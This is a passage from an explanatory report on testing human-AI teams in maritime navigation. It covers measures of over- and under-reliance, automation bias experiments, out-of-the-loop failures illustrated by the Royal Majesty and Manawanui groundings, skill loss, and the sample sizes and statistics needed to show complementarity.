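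Mosier, Palmer and Degani made a similar comparison in a flight simulator in 1992. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so. Only 25% of those with a traditional checklist made that error. Some of this 50-point difference may be due to the traditional checklist itself, if it made pilots do more of the checking.

The same subtraction works for omissions. If officers with the AI miss an unflagged boat in 28% of runs and officers without it miss the boat in 12%, the AI's failure to flag the boat accounts for 16 percentage points. The experimenter should also measure the effect of correct advice in the same encounters, because the harm from wrong advice has to be weighed against the benefit from correct advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) likewise recommends testing how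 people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

### Does 71% compliance rule out blind following?

Participants searching for one hostile ship among six followed 71% of the aid's wrong highlights. Patton and colleagues note that this is lower than the aid's 87% reliability, and conclude that participants were not always following the aid blindly or at random.

The 71% compliance rate on wrong-advice trials rules out two simple patterns. It would have been 100% if everyone had always followed the aid, and about 87% if everyone had followed it in a random 87% of trials. But the aid's reliability is not a threshold above which compliance counts as blind following. If the aid had been right only 60% of the time, 71% compliance would have exceeded its reliability, even though people would have been no more likely to follow a wrong highlight.

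The 71% also doesn't show how many errors the highlight caused, because nobody did the same trials without it. Unaided participants were wrong in about 50% of trials overall. If the wrong-advice trials were no harder than average, the wrong highlight added at least 21 points to the error rate. But the random moves that caused the algorithm's errors may have misled people too. If unaided participants would have been wrong in 65% of those trials, the highlight might have added as little as 6 points. To find out, researchers could record the ships' movements in these trials and replay them to new participants, half with the highlight and half without.

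Pharmer and colleagues compared how often participants followed an aid's wrong advice and its correct advice. In their second experiment, students followed 56.6% of the wrong advice and 75.3% of the correct advice. The researchers took the gap as a sign that students sometimes noticed the aid's errors.

Students who never noticed an error could have produced the same gap. Suppose they follow the aid without thinking in 32% of encounters and ignore it in the other 68%, where they pick the better direction 64% of the time by themselves. Their choices then match

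- correct advice in 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.64 = 75.5% of encounters
- wrong advice in 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.36 = 56.5% of encounters

These rates almost exactly match the observed ones. The gap appears because people who choose fairly well on their own will agree with good advice more often than with bad advice, even if they ignore both. The real students may still have caught some errors, but we can't tell from the compliance rates.

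Pharmer and colleagues also wanted to bring compliance closer to the aid's reliability. An example in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows why this goal is doubtful. An AI is right in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations, so compliance equals reliability. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations, they get all ten decisions right, but if the seven they follow include all three wrong ones, they get only four right.

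### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures for experiments in which people judge a case, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer.

Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

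Over-reliance lowers relative self-reliance, the rate at which people keep their own correct answers. Under-reliance lowers relative AI reliance, the rate at which they accept correct advice. These are the two rates given earlier for the clinical studies.

Other common measures combine good and bad switches. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the switch fraction alongside the pair. This is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which is the fraction of the way people move from their first estimate to the AI's. If an officer first estimates a passing distance of 1.0 mile, the AI says 0.4 and the officer settles on 0.7, the weight of advice is 0.5, whether the true distance is 0.4 or 1.0.

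Terminology also varies. In a table by Raees and Papangelis, one label for switching to correct advice is "beneficial over-reliance", so readers need to check what each rate measures before comparing rates across papers.

The paired measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree at first, because these cases don't show which of the two the person relied on. The measures therefore miss any harm done when an officer doesn't check a false AIS position against the radar because the AI agrees with them. Comparing officers with and without AI advice would reveal this harm.

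Low relative self-reliance is not always a fault either. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If an AI is more accurate than the officer and all its errors are random, the officer does best by always following it, which gives a relative self-reliance of zero. An officer can score highly on both measures only if something in the encounter reveals when the AI is wrong.

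Both measures also require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may become anchored to that first answer. For an AI that gives its advice immediately, the comparison with unaided officers is the better test.

### Why less over-reliance may not improve the score

A remedy that makes people more sceptical can reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance by the same amount. In Team B's 100 encounters from the earlier example, the officer and AI were both right in 72, only the AI was right in 16, and only the officer was right in 8. Suppose the company then warns its officers that the AI makes mistakes.

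| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 62.5% |
| Correct judgements kept, out of 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Relative self-reliance | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Encounters resolved safely, out of 100 | 87 | 87 |

With the warning, over-reliance errors fall from five to three but under-reliance errors rise from four to six, so the team still resolves one encounter fewer than the AI alone. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would call the warning a success, while one who looked only at the total would miss that it changed how officers used the AI.

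Scepticism also does more harm as the AI improves, because the AI is right in more of the disagreements. The warning could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice tends to cause collisions while rejecting correct advice tends to cause only delays, which is a reason to report the two kinds of error separately.

### Why people overrule reliable aids

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people with a highly accurate aid usually do worse than the aid alone. It cites a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The article argues that research focused for too long on what happens when the AI is wrong, and that it is now more important to study what happens when the AI is right and the person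 disagrees.

In-Mind offers several explanations. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it, so just approving the AI's answer feels wrong. They tend to act as if the AI were less accurate than it is, even after seeing its record. They may also reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. An officer of the watch probably feels a strong need to contribute, because the officer will have to answer for a collision whatever the software recommended.

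Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, had 36 people look for financial fraud with a decision aid. They told some participants that the aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable and told others nothing about its reliability. Only people who believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a detection task and found that their efficiency in using an aid, relative to the best possible strategy, fell as the aid became more useful.

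In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people used software to help them decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Those who trusted the software gained more accuracy from it than those who distrusted it, but they also seemed to accept more of its errors. On average, neither group was as accurate as the software alone.

An officer may have good reason to doubt a system's stated reliability. A system that was right 98% of the time on one route may do worse in different traffic or weather, and the officer usually can't check. Under-reliance is therefore easier to call a mistake in a laboratory, where the stated figure is true, than on a ship's bridge.

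### Showing the AI's reasoning

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) is the most detailed of these tests of transparency. In it, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed land, sea or air vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, a more transparent display also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, the scoring included. When the aid left out a condition, that condition's symbol was missing from the display, so a careful participant could spot the error.

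With the transparent display, students accepted more correct advice, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. They also made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. But they did not reject significantly more wrong advice, even though the display contained the evidence against it. Nearly all of the improvement in their d′ came from less under-reliance.

Written explanations had a similar effect in other experiments. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' test of 200 people, explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one version of the advice and 3.8 in another. People overruled 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that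 could be due to chance.

A gain of that size doesn't require anybody to recognise an error. If explanations make people accept an extra 4% of all advice, and 75% of the advice is right, the score gains 3 points from right advice and loses 1 point from wrong advice, for a net rise of 2 points. If the AI were wrong more than half the time, the same explanations would lower the score. In the two laboratory ship tasks, showing the aid's reasons or its confidence did not detectably reduce over-reliance.

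### Showing the AI's confidence

In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and were told that these labels meant 90% and 60%. Seeing the labels made no overall difference to accuracy, workload or trust.

When the label showed that the aid's confidence was only moderate, the students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, and d′ did not change significantly. This is the same tradeoff as in the warning example. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than guessing between two options, so rejecting it helps only people who can do better than 60% on those missions by themselves.

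The paper contrasts this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft. Confidence information made the pilots less prone to automation bias, but the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy. A confidence display on a ship's bridge is likely to help most if the AI's confidence is low in encounters where the officer is more often right than the AI. A supplier can check this only by testing officers alone on those encounters.

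### Asking for a judgement first

In the experiment with veterinary radiologists described earlier, making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's results went with 4 points more accuracy when the AI was wrong and 2 points less when it was right. If w is the share of cases where the AI is wrong, the change in the score is

4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2

Judging before seeing the AI's advice gives a net benefit only if the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. If the AI is wrong in 6% of cases, judging first would lead to a net loss of about 1.6 points. The study was small, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but a remedy that mainly protects against wrong advice will rarely help overall when the AI is highly accurate. A shipowner might limit it to encounters where the system is known to be weak and the officer has time to judge first.

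### Practising with planted errors

Training can include cases where the AI is wrong, so that people learn to expect mistakes. Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail affected people's later behaviour more than seeing it work reliably. A few planted errors may therefore be enough to change how officers check the AI, but they may also make officers reject good advice.

In a study of 249 people, *Knowing About Knowing* tested a tutorial that showed how AI advice can be wrong. People who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. The tutorial helped them judge themselves more accurately and rely on the AI more appropriately, but it could make reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves. The same training might therefore improve how an overconfident captain relies on AI but worsen how an unsure junior officer does.

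To test such training at sea, researchers could randomly assign half the officers to practise with an AI that makes several planted errors and half with one that makes none. Both groups would then face new encounters with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. The wrong advice should include types of error that were absent from the training, because an officer who has learned to spot a missing radar target may still accept a badly timed turn. The correct-advice encounters are needed because a course that taught officers to reject all advice would otherwise appear to work.

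## What happens when the AI fails or is taken away?

Officers stay on guard when a test plants an AI error every few encounters. On a ship, an AI may work well for months and then fail during one watch, when the officer no longer expects it. Such a failure barely changes an average score, because nearly all the encounters are ordinary.

Suppose an AI fails in 5 of 1,000 encounters. With the AI as a decision aid, officers resolve 96% of the normal encounters and four of the five failures. Under supervised autonomy, the team resolves 99% of the normal encounters but only one of the five failures, because supervisors notice the others too late. The overall rates are 95.9% for the decision aid and 98.6% for supervised autonomy.

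Supervised autonomy may be the better choice here, since it leaves about 14 encounters unsafe instead of 41. But the ranking can reverse if the unsafe normal encounters are mostly passes that are slightly too close and the unresolved failures are mostly collisions. In this example, it reverses once an unresolved failure counts as much as ten close passes.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

*Change detection* defines the out-of-the-loop problem as people's inability to control an automated system when the automation fails or malfunctions. An officer steering through traffic has to keep reading ranges and bearings, but one supervising an AI can leave that to the AI and may then have to work out where every ship is before taking over.

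Failure detection is the share of failures that people notice before a set deadline. The experimenter should also count false alarms, as with other yes-or-no decisions.

Takeover time runs from the start of the failure to the first action that gives the person control. Its average can mislead because it usually leaves out people who never took over. Suppose that with one display, 8 of 12 supervisors take over after an average of 40 seconds and the other 4 never do. With another display, all 12 take over after an average of 70 seconds. The first display has the better average but leaves four ships in danger. The share of supervisors in control after 30, 60 and 120 seconds is more informative. The AI-alone condition helps set the deadline for taking over, because it shows how soon the ship gets into danger if nobody intervenes.

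Return-to-manual performance is how well people do the task themselves once the automation is gone. The right comparison is with people who never had it:

return-to-manual cost = score of people who never had the AI − score of people who have just lost it

For example, officers might resolve 95% of encounters while using the AI and 76% after the experimenter switches it off, a drop of 19 points. If officers who worked without the AI throughout resolve 80%, then four of those points are a return-to-manual deficit and the other 15 are the loss of the AI's help.

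### Simulated submarine tracking

Submarine crews track surrounding vessels on a display. *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Chen, Visser and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments on this task. The automation helped participants gather and analyse information but left every decision to them.

Participants with automation had worse situation awareness than those without it, whether the automation was always on, switched on and off by the participants, or switched on and off by the system according to how busy the task was. Participants whose automation was always on performed better and reported less workload than those without it. These benefits were smaller when participants controlled the automation and absent when the system did.

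None of these arrangements significantly harmed people's performance when they returned to manual control. But all of them made people worse at another, unautomated task that required similar information. A test that scored only the automated tasks would not have shown this decline. A ship's officer might similarly avoid other ships more safely with an AI but pay less attention to shallow water.

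Tatasciore and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, studied more extensive automation. Participants monitored the position and heading of contacts to classify them, mark their closest point of approach and dive when necessary. One group had no automation, a second had automation that recommended actions, and a third had automation that carried them out. Late in the task, the automation began to recommend or make wrong classifications.

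When the automation made recommendations, people performed better on the automated tasks and had a lower workload, but they did worse on the task that wasn't automated. When the automation acted on its own, workload was also lower, and performance on the automated tasks was perfect until the failure because the system did them. Compared with people who had no automation, this group showed no loss in situation awareness, in performance on the non-automated task, or in manual performance after the failure.

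However, people whose system acted automatically were less likely to notice the failure than people whose system made recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had never had automation. A test that measured only how well people performed once they returned to manual work would have shown no problem with this system.

Based on theory and earlier pooled evidence, Tatasciore and colleagues expected that more automation would usually improve performance and reduce workload, but worsen situation awareness and return-to-manual performance. Their results fit the expected benefits better than the expected drawbacks. Recommendations may have kept people looking at the contacts, which would explain why they noticed the failure more often. Checking each recommendation also takes time, which could explain why they did worse on the other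 task.

With automatic action, complementarity was impossible on the automated tasks before the failure, because the team's score was the automation's own.

### Steering by hand or on autopilot

Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, tested how automation affects navigation itself. At a laboratory in Berlin, 16 students without a boating licence sailed a simulated coastal ship through a Danish fjord. Each student steered one route with a joystick and followed another on autopilot. Half the students had light extra tasks, such as cancelling an alarm. The other half also had harder ones, such as remembering a four-digit number for a minute. The researchers froze the simulator three times on each route and asked about nearby ships, the ship's position, the water depth and the next turn.

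Situation awareness was lower on autopilot than under manual steering (p = 0.0008) and lower with high workload than with low workload (p = 0.019). It was lowest on autopilot with high workload, so the autopilot did not make up for the extra tasks. Anticipation suffered most. On autopilot, students were also worse at saying how many ships were close but better at describing buildings on the shore. They seem to have been looking around, but less at what mattered for navigation.

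The two questions about anticipation were how far away the next waypoint was and how the course would change there. A person steering by hand needs those numbers, while a person on autopilot can ignore them, so part of the effect may reflect what each job required people to read. Asking where the other ships would be in five minutes would have been a better test of anticipating danger. The autopilot also never failed, so the experiment doesn't show whether lower situation awareness would have delayed a takeover.

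### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had no AI in the modern sense, but its 1995 grounding shows how a small failure can get past many checks. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to an antenna cable.

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June. About 52 minutes later, the GPS antenna cable separated at a connection. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, compass heading and measured speed. These estimates did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The autopilot kept steering by them, and for about 34 hours the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned track.

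On the second evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west, but the setting sun's glare kept him from checking by eye. The second officer took over at 20:00. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, later explaining that the GPS showed the ship on track. He took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

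| Check | Why it did not reveal the failure |
|---|---|
| Receiver's alarm | It chirped for one second in the chart room, and the installer had not connected a louder external alarm |
| Receiver's screen | It showed the small letters "DR" and "SOL", but the officers noticed only the position |
| Warning in the data | The receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read that mark |
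| Position alarm | It compared two estimates based on the same compass and speed data, so they agreed |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | The officers copied them from the same GPS receiver |
| Loran-C, a separate radio-navigation receiver | It had no known fault, but the officers did not use it for a careful comparison |
| Depth alarm | The crew had left it at 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |

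This system would probably have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because it had worked well for more than three years. Even if the ship was at sea for only half that time, the 34 bad hours were less than 0.3% of its time at sea.

Short trials would also have missed the problem. The ship drifted 17 miles in 34 hours, or half a mile per hour, so a 25-minute simulator run would have left it only about 400 metres off track. Near Bermuda, the navigator expected the GPS and Loran-C positions to differ by as much as a mile anyway.

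Even a planted GPS fault might have given false reassurance. Earlier GPS interruptions had made the radar map jump and set off the position alarm, and the crew had a routine for handling them. An experimenter who reproduced that fault would have seen the officers respond, but would have needed a failure that didn't trigger the alarm to find out how much they depended on it.

The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance as a probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, object that a list of missed opportunities does not explain why the officers' actions made sense to them. The letters on the GPS screen were about a sixth the size of the position figures, and officers looked at the screen to read the position. The captain's visits to the bridge, which led to no corrections, may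 have reassured them further.

A simulator could help determine how much weight to give each explanation. If nine out of ten qualified crews miss the same failure, the equipment needs to change, because replacing the officers will do little. A crew's own habits matter more if it is the only one in ten to miss the failure.

### Later accidents

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS *Manawanui* was surveying the seabed near a reef in Samoa. The times below come from the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui*, which used the ship's voyage recorder.

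| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship is on autopilot, heading towards land |
| 18:14:47 | The officer tries to turn to starboard, but the thrusters hold the old heading |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:17:00 | The officer has ordered full power astern, but the thrusters still push the ship ahead |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
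| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains control |

According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the crew mistakenly believed that the thruster controls had failed, when the ship was still in autopilot. The first step in the drill for a thruster failure was to take the ship out of autopilot, which would have solved the problem. Everyone survived, but the ship sank the next day.

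The crew had 3 minutes and 12 seconds between the first ineffective turn order and the grounding, and took 12 minutes and 53 seconds to regain control. They didn't realise that the autopilot was still steering. It had not failed, so a test that only made the automation break down would not have covered this case. The inquiry found twelve contributing factors, including training, supervision and planning, so the accident cannot be attributed to automation alone.

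Taking over can also make things worse, as it did for two participants in the Norwegian simulator experiment. On the cruise ship *Crown Princess* in 2006, the second officer reacted to an unexpectedly fast turn with incorrect wheel commands, which MarineLink reported as the probable cause of the accident. The *Sage Catherine Lane* ran aground after its autopilot failed while the captain was out of the wheelhouse. The NTSB concluded that the captain's absence left too little time to respond.

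These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often.

### Testing an unexpected failure

Each participant can experience a first AI failure only once. Afterwards they know that the AI can fail and may watch it more closely. A test with 24 officers therefore gives only 24 first failures, however many encounters each completes.

The AI should run reliably for most of the session and then fail without warning. Officers should know that equipment faults are possible, as they are at sea, but not whether or when one will occur. The experimenter can randomly assign them to a decision aid, supervised autonomy or no AI, and give everyone the same dangerous encounter at the same point. The group without AI shows how many officers would have missed the danger anyway.

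The type of failure also affects what the experiment tests. A shutdown with a loud alarm mainly tests how quickly people can take over, while a frozen picture or a slowly drifting position also tests whether they notice the failure. To test for the confusion seen on the *Manawanui*, the experimenter could leave the AI in control after an interruption and see whether the officer checks if the AI is still steering before ordering a turn. If each officer faces only one type of failure, testing more types leaves fewer officers for each, so it is best to start with the failure the system's engineers consider most likely to go unnoticed.

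Some of these tests should last a full watch, because a 25-minute run is too short to reproduce the effects of prolonged monitoring. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) wrote in its 2025 annual report that "humans do not make good monitors" (quoted in Nautilus Federation, *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*, 2025). Riviera (2025) reports that MAIB investigations have found lone watchkeepers becoming disinterested and fatigued when they constantly monitor instead of actively navigating.

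Putting 24 officers through one full four-hour watch each takes 96 hours of simulator time, enough for about 230 runs of 25 minutes. An experimenter could use short runs to measure normal performance and keep the full watches for testing the first failure. If the failure comes after 20 minutes for half the officers and after three hours for the rest, comparing the two groups shows how far a short test overstates officers' vigilance.

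### Do mariners lose their skills?

An officer who takes over from an AI may need a few minutes to locate the surrounding ships before steering as well as ever, whereas one who has lost skill will still steer worse an hour later. To test for skill loss, researchers therefore need to have officers work without the AI after weeks or months of using it, and give them enough time to study the traffic before each run.

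Researchers could first test all the officers without the AI, then randomly assign half to use it at work for three months. All the officers would then handle new encounters of similar difficulty without the AI.

skill loss = change in the group without the AI − change in the group with the AI

If officers without the AI improve from 80% to 81% and those with it fall from 80% to 74%, the estimated loss is 1 − (−6) = 7 percentage points. The comparison group matters because officers may improve just from repeating the test.

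The experiments above give little evidence about lasting skill loss. The submarine studies measured performance soon after the automation failed or stopped, and the Berlin students had no professional skill to lose. Participants in Patton and colleagues' study became less accurate after losing their aid, but that was within a single session.

The *Royal Majesty* grounding is not clear evidence of skill loss either. The ship's chief officer had been going to sea since 1971, and all four navigating officers had worked on ships without an integrated bridge system. They knew how to compare two position sources and identify a buoy, but they had stopped doing so reliably. That is a change of habit, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

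Seafarers in the survey by Jirak and colleagues feared that juniors would never learn to judge traffic. Retesting experienced officers cannot measure this, because it only shows whether they have lost skills they already had. Researchers would need to train some cadets with the AI and others without it, then test both groups unaided.

Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* quotes the engineer Martyn Thomas, who argues that automated systems should sometimes be turned off because people are the backup and aren't getting practice. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much practice is enough. A third group in the three-month test could use the AI on most watches and navigate without it once a week. If that group kept its original score while the regular AI users got worse, a shipowner would have evidence for setting aside a weekly watch without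 the AI.

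## How far can a result be trusted beyond the test?

A simulator test covers a few dozen officers, a dozen or so encounters and one version of the software, but a shipowner wants to know what would happen with other officers, in other traffic, over several years.

### Testing against both baselines

To show complementarity, a team has to beat both the officers alone and the AI alone, so the experimenter makes two comparisons. Each gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a lead at least this large if the team were really no better. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* explains that when every comparison must succeed, the overall result is significant only if the largest p-value is significant. Medical researchers use the same rule to check whether two drugs together work better than each alone, as *Overcoming endocrine resistance due to reduced PTEN levels*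 does with pairs of cancer drugs.

Testing the team only against the higher-scoring baseline isn't enough. The hypothetical results below use the numbers of runs from the sample design described earlier, and the p-values treat every run as independent.

| Condition | Safe encounters | Team's lead | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 134 of 144 (93.1%) | | |
| AI alone | 1,056 of 1,200 (88.0%) | 5.1 points | 0.015 |
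| Officers alone | 126 of 144 (87.5%) | 5.6 points | 0.055 |

The team clearly beats the AI alone, which scored higher than the officers alone. But the officers' score is based on far fewer runs, so their true score may be higher than 87.5%. The p-value for complementarity is 0.055, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Taking the higher of two noisy scores also biases the estimated gain downward. If the officers and the AI both have a true success rate of 88%, the higher score in a test of this size will average about 89.1%, so the team's gain will look about 1.1 points too small. The bias nearly disappears when one baseline is clearly better than the other.

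Showing that a team outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone takes more data than showing that it outperforms one of them. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the chance that both do could be as low as 60%. In the simulations in *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments*, showing that each of two drugs contributed took eight times as many patients as showing that the combination worked.

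### A worked example from inventory control

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested humans alone, AI alone and human-AI teams in a classroom game about ordering stock. The 69 participants were to manage three products, each with a different kind of help. In the "human alone" condition, they saw a simple algorithm's recommendation. In the team condition, they also saw a language model's recommendation and reasons. In the third, the model placed the orders and participants could guide it every four periods. The researchers also ran the model alone 100 times per product.

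The score was profit as a share of the revenue from meeting all demand with no stock left over. The team averaged 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better baseline. When people only gave guidance, the average was 0.464, slightly below the model alone, so the team's gain depended on how people and AI worked together.

The researchers used a bootstrap to estimate how much the gain might change with different participants. For each product and condition, they drew participants at random from the original group, allowing repeats, to form a new group of the same size. They then recalculated the gain. Over 10,000 repetitions, the gain almost never disappeared (one-sided p = 0.0001).

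This is strong evidence of an average gain on those three products. But the bootstrap resampled only the participants, not the products, so the result is weak evidence of a gain on a fourth product.

The average can also improve even if no officer working with the AI outperforms both the AI and their own unaided score. Suppose half the officers resolve 96 of 100 encounters alone, the other half resolve 80, and the AI resolves 90. If the weaker officers copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the teams average 93. That beats the officers' average of 88 and the AI's 90, but the stronger officers still score 96 and the weaker ones only match the AI. The owner still benefits, but only because each officer relied on whichever was more accurate, their own judgment or the AI.

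Baek and colleagues also compared aided scores with a stricter benchmark, which gives each person the better of their own unaided score and the AI's. Nobody played the same product both with and without the AI, so they had to compare different people.

| Product | Average gain over the stricter benchmark | 95% confidence interval | Estimated minimum share of people who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.004 to 0.091 | 60.5% |
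| 2 | −0.012 | −0.037 to 0.009 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 0.022 | −0.034 to 0.074 | 35.9% |

The three gains average 0.019, less than half the headline figure. If we treat the products as a random sample of all products, the 95% interval for that average runs from about −0.055 to 0.094. Three products are too few to show that the gain would carry over to others.

The last column comes from comparing two distributions. For example, suppose 70% of officers have a benchmark of 85 or less, but only 30% of aided officers score 85 or less. At least 40% of officers must then have scored above their benchmark with the aid. The researchers looked for the score at which this gap was largest.

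These minimum shares are less certain than they look. Because the largest gap can never be negative, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 17 percentage points between two groups of about 21 people from the same population. The 60.5% is well above that, but the other two shares could more easily be due to chance. The minimum also doesn't show how many people did worse. If 16 of 24 officers gain six points and the other 8 lose six, the average gain is two points, but a third of the watches are less safe than before.

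### Resampling officers and encounters

A ship test should estimate how its result would change with different officers and encounters. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare how radiologists read scans with and without AI. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* recommends designs and analyses that account for variation in both the readers and the cases. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review that pooled such studies, lacked the data to account for both and states that its confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

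For the sample design with 24 officers and 12 encounters, the experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 24 officers at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 12 encounters in the same way.
3. Keep the runs in which a drawn officer steered a drawn encounter, counting repeats, along with the AI's own runs of those encounters.
4. Calculate the team's lead over the officers alone and its lead over the AI alone.
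5. Repeat these steps 10,000 times and check that each lead is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

With only 12 encounters, the result will often be uncertain however many officers take part. Suppose the team's lead varies between encounters with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error from the choice of encounters is then 10/√12, or 2.9 points, so the 95% interval extends about six points either way. Narrowing it to two points either way would take about 100 encounters.

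A statistical model can also account for both kinds of variation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used one that let participants differ in skill and test items differ in difficulty. Three ways of combining people and AI each beat both people alone and AI alone (p < 0.001). But the model did not let the size of the benefit vary from person to person or item to item, so it may understate the uncertainty. When majority votes were analysed instead of individual answers, no condition differed significantly from people alone.

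### How many encounters does a test need?

To distinguish two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% level, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 90% and 88%, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 independent encounters. At ten minutes each, that is about 640 hours of simulator time per condition.

Repeated encounters by the same officer are not independent, because a good officer tends to do well in all of them. If each officer steers k encounters in one condition, the required number of encounters, n, must be multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)r, where r measures how alike one officer's results are. With six encounters each and an r of 0.05, each condition needs about 4,800 encounters, or 800 officers. The experiment would need fewer officers if each one worked in every condition.

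Extra AI runs reduce the number of team encounters needed to compare the team with the AI. If the experimenter knows almost exactly that the AI succeeds 88% of the time, it takes about 2,000 team encounters instead of 3,800 to show that a team with a 90% success rate does better. Comparing the team with unaided officers still requires the full number of encounters.

With 144 runs per condition, an experimenter can reliably detect a gain only if it is at least about nine percentage points, such as from 88% to 97%. Scores such as passing distance may need fewer runs because they record more information than a pass or fail.

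### What zero collisions can show

Suppose a test has 56 runs, as the Norwegian supervision experiment did, and none ends in a collision. The highest collision rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/56) = 5.2%

For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shortcut of dividing three by the number of cases. Here, 3/56 is 5.4%, so 56 runs without a collision can't rule out a rate of one collision in every 20 difficult encounters, which would be intolerable.

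Even the 5% limit assumes that the runs were independent, but the Norwegian experiment had only seven participants. If the result depended entirely on who was supervising, there would be only seven independent results, and the limit would be 35%.

Real collisions are rare. Rawson and Brito, in *A Critique of the Use of Domain Analysis for Spatial Collision Risk*, use an earlier estimate that 4.9 in every 100,000 close encounters end in a collision. A team would need about 61,000 encounters without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than that.

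### Showing that a team is not much worse

Sometimes an owner only needs to know that the team is not much worse than its better member. For example, the law may require an officer in charge, and the owner may want to check that the team with the officer performs nearly as well as the AI alone. A non-inferiority test uses a margin, the largest acceptable loss in performance, which is set before the trial. The team passes if the confidence interval for its difference from each baseline excludes losses that large or larger.

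The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that a team performs as well as the AI alone. If a team resolves 131 of 144 encounters (91%) and the AI alone resolves 93% of 1,200, the difference is not significant. But the 95% interval runs from about seven points worse to three points better, so the team fails a test that requires it to be no more than two points worse. If the team and the AI are really equal at 93%, the team would need about 1,300 encounters to have an 80% chance of passing that test against the AI.

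A wide enough margin would let almost any system pass, so the owner should base the margin on the harm that the extra failures it allows would cause. The test in *Improved Efficiency for Cross-Arm Comparisons via Platform Designs* (2021) also requires a treatment to meet an absolute standard. This requirement would suit ships, where a team could otherwise pass by being almost as good as a human and an AI that are each unsafe alone.

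### Near misses in place of collisions

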